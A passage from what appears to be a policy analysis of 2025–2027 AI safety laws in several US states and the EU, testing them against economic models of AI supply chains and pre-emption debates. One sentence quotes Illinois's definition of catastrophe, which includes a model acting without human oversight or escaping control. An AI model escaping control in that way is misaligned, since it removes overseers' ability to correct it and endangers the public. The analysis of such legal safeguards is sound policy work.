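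| New York RAISE Act | developers of the largest models | published safety framework, incident reports in 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | developers of the largest models | the same as New York, plus yearly outside audits | January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | firms that use automated tools in important decisions, and their suppliers | notices, records, consumer rights | January 2027 |
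| New York chatbot laws | chatbot operators | efforts to detect suicidal users; limits on manipulating minors | 2025 and June 2027 |

### Three state laws for the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois use the same size thresholds. Their laws cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Only a handful of models are above the computing threshold, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any developer whose models are available in those states, wherever the developer is based.

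The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and decides whether to release a model. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The act doesn't specify how safe a model has to be.

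New York's law is similar. Its portal for registering large developers opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same maximum fines in Illinois. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales.

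The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a company doesn't take on a developer's duties by buying an ordinary AI application. It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model has those duties. The Illinois definition might cover such a company, because it counts the computing used for the original training run as well as for fine-tuning, but the heavier duties would still apply only if the company's revenue passed $500 million.

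These laws therefore regulate the generalist but not most specialists. In the supply-chain model, a minimum standard that applies only to the generalist never lowers safety, so the model gives no reason to expect these three laws to backfire.

The thresholds exempt some rivals, which was the danger in the racing models. A developer that stays just under 10²⁶ operations has no duties. For now this probably matters little, because writing a framework and filing reports hardly slows a covered developer. It would matter more if a later law with the same thresholds limited the pace of development.

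New York and Illinois also require large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. In Fudenberg and Koh's economic model, voluntary restraint breaks down when firms can hide new AI models from each other for too long. The summaries don't solve that problem, because Illinois keeps them confidential, so the state can learn about a hidden model but rival firms can't.

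### The EU's timetable

The EU regulates both layers. The AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a model or an AI system and sells it under their own name, and a "deployer" as anyone who uses a system in their work. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model is the provider of that tool, and the employer who uses it is the deployer.

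Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and tell firms that build on them what the models can and can't do. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Makers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model makers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

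Application firms were supposed to face their main duties from the same month. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. But the Act's transparency rules, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, have applied to these firms since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

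The delay keeps the EU's order of events the reverse of the harmful case for at least a year longer than planned. It also creates a different way for a rule to backfire. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the firm can keep selling new copies. Suppose a firm could spend €200,000 to develop a fairer version of its hiring tool and earn an extra €300,000 from it. Without the law, the firm would develop the new version. If the redesign also brought the tool under the Act, and complying cost €150,000, the firm would lose €50,000, so it would keep the old version.

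Most AI products may not keep the exemption for long, since their makers often switch to a newer general-purpose model. But that depends on whether regulators treat the switch as a significant change. Public authorities' systems lose the exemption in August 2030 whether or not they change.

### Rules close to the harmful case

The laws bind different firms for different kinds of risk, which the supply-chain model can't show because it has only one kind of safety. From December 2027, the start-up with the hiring tool will have to control bias and poor accuracy in it. The maker of the underlying model has to provide documentation and, if the model is large enough, guard against systemic risks. But the Act sets no limit on how biased that model may be when used for hiring, so only the start-up has a standard to meet for that risk.

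It isn't yet known whether the standard will be weak, because the detailed technical standards are late. Article 25 of the Act is a partial safeguard. It requires firms that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Such an agreement could help a start-up check how much safety work went into the AI model, which the two firms in Laufer and colleagues' economic model would need to do to write a better contract. But the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so it won't help until the duties in that part begin.

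New York's chatbot laws are closer to the harmful case today. Since 2025, operators of AI companions have had to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. From June 2027, a second law will restrict emotionally manipulative or flattering responses to minors. Both laws apply to the operator of the finished product and cover risks that customers notice, and the supply-chain model predicts the most harm under those conditions. Because every operator now has to screen for suicidal users, a model maker might put less work into how the model itself responds to them.

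Model makers that run their own chatbots have less reason to cut their safety work if the law covers those chatbots too. Suppose the generalist in the supply-chain model's worked example also sells a chatbot that runs on its AI model with nothing added, and keeps all the chatbot's revenue. With no rule, the chatbot's safety is 0.75 and the specialist's product reaches 1. As with the medical floor in the earlier example, a floor of 0.90 on the specialist alone lowers both, the chatbot to 0.50 and the specialist's product to 0.90. If the floor covers both products, the generalist has to build its model to 0.90, and the specialist's product rises to 1.15. This protection fails if the generalist can add filters to its own chatbot and sell other firms the model without them.

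The EU's new ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 and also applies to finished systems. A provider breaks the law if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus defines adequate safeguards partly by the state of the art, so this minimum standard is unlikely to be weak, and it rises as practice improves. The possible safeguards it lists include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. An application firm usually can't do much of this itself, so it has to demand it from the model maker.

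### Colorado's lighter law

Colorado's new law on the users of AI is far from a minimum safety standard. It requires notices and records for automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It replaces a 2024 law that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and deployers to assess their systems every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old law was due to start (Morrison Foerster 2026). The new law takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

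The new law doesn't say how accurate or fair a tool must be, so it gives developers no reason to leave accuracy and fairness to their customers. It does require developers to document the kinds of data they trained on and the tool's limits, and to pass this information on, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The law also voids any contract that makes one firm pay for another's violations. A deployer therefore can't make its supplier cover the deployer's fines, which can reach $20,000 per violation, but it can still insist on safety tests before it buys.

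### Duties that developers write for themselves

The economic models apply only loosely to most of these laws, because requiring a developer to publish a framework does not set a minimum level of safety. The developer decides what the framework promises, and the law then holds the developer to that promise. Dickens, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until somebody can prove it safe, discusses this problem in the blog post *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026). A requirement to publish and follow a framework may make companies safer, or it may lead them to publish weak frameworks that commit them to nothing.

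Suppose a developer plans ten outside tests before each release but sometimes manages only eight. While its framework is voluntary, it can promise ten. If the state can fine it for a broken promise, it has a reason to promise only eight. Its testing wouldn't change at first, but staff who treat the framework as their target may eventually stop at eight. The law would then have backfired even though no supply chain was involved.

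Illinois makes such a retreat visible by requiring a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. The state's yearly audits could lead companies to keep more of their promises or to make fewer, because audits make promises harder to break and so riskier to make. California's law has been in force since January 2026, so researchers could already compare the frameworks companies published before and after that date. A fall in the number of specific commitments would support Dickens's worry, though companies may also drop commitments for competitive reasons.

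### Congress and the state laws

The United States has no federal law of this kind, and much of the argument in Congress is about whether a federal law should override state ones, which is called pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, the bill would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate deployers.

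The bill would cover developers above 10²⁶ operations, so the largest model makers would still have some duties. But state legislators who wanted to do more would have a reason to regulate application firms instead, because fewer of those rules would be open to challenge. This sort of pre-emption would unintentionally move state law towards the harmful case.

In November 2026 one of the sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would make the bill a minimum standard, so state laws would survive if they protected people more than the federal law did. She hasn't released the full text, and it isn't clear who would decide which law is more protective. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster than Congress.

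### Does a weak rule lead to a stronger one?

Dickens thinks weak rules do little on their own to prevent a catastrophe and are useful mainly for what they may lead to. They can create an agency that knows who is building powerful systems, reveal frightening incidents, and get politicians used to regulating AI. But politicians may feel that the existing rules are enough, and campaigners may spend time on weak bills instead of strong ones. Dickens sees little risk of the latter in publicly supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither was competing with a stronger bill. Dickens concludes that weak rules are good but strong ones are much better.

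The evidence on what follows is thin. Dickens's best source is a 1983 review, by Beaman and colleagues, of experiments on whether people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some experiments found the opposite effect. Even clear results would have been weak evidence about legislatures, which are subject to lobbying and elections.

Recent AI laws give examples of both patterns. California's law came first, New York cut the deadline for reporting incidents from California's 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois then added outside audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) calls "a significant step further". But these were three different legislatures, so the sequence shows that states copy and extend each other's laws, not that passing a weak law makes a state want a stronger one. Colorado replaced a strict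 law with a weaker one before the strict one took effect. Utah's bill for large developers died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

Pre-emption is a more concrete reason to worry about weak rules than fatigue is. If Congress passed a weak law that overrode state laws, companies would lose duties they already had. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a safety group thought a House draft from June did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. At a debate in December, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, objected to the three-year limit on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

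Illinois lets a developer comply with its AI law by following a federal one, but only if the federal law is about as strict or stricter and also requires outside audits. Congress could still override that condition.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Matthew Petti's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that would-be regulators, including the heads of AI companies, want an "unaccountable monopoly" to keep control of the technology. Petti thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public knowing less about AI and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses.

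His argument is stronger against proposals for such a ban than against current laws. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to get a regulator's approval for a new general-purpose model. Illinois comes closest, because from January 2027 a large developer can't operate there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The frontier laws also require companies to publish more information, although they may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

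The size thresholds also work against entrenchment, at least for now. Suppose a framework, reports and an audit cost $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and about 1% for one just over the $500 million threshold. A company just below the threshold pays little or nothing. Like approval costs for medical devices, these costs weigh most on the smallest firms that must pay them, but here those firms are already large. The bigger distortion may be the sudden increase in costs when a company crosses the threshold. The EU had a similar problem with firms that outgrow its definition of a small business, and the Omnibus extends some of the easier terms for small businesses to somewhat larger firms.

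Rules on applications are more likely to burden small firms. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, said at the December debate that inconsistent state requirements cost smaller businesses the most and may lead some services to leave a state. He has an interest in a single national rule, but a small company does face real costs when it has to meet several states' chatbot or age-verification laws at once. A generalist could sell the company a ready-made compliance service, which would make it even more dependent on its supplier.
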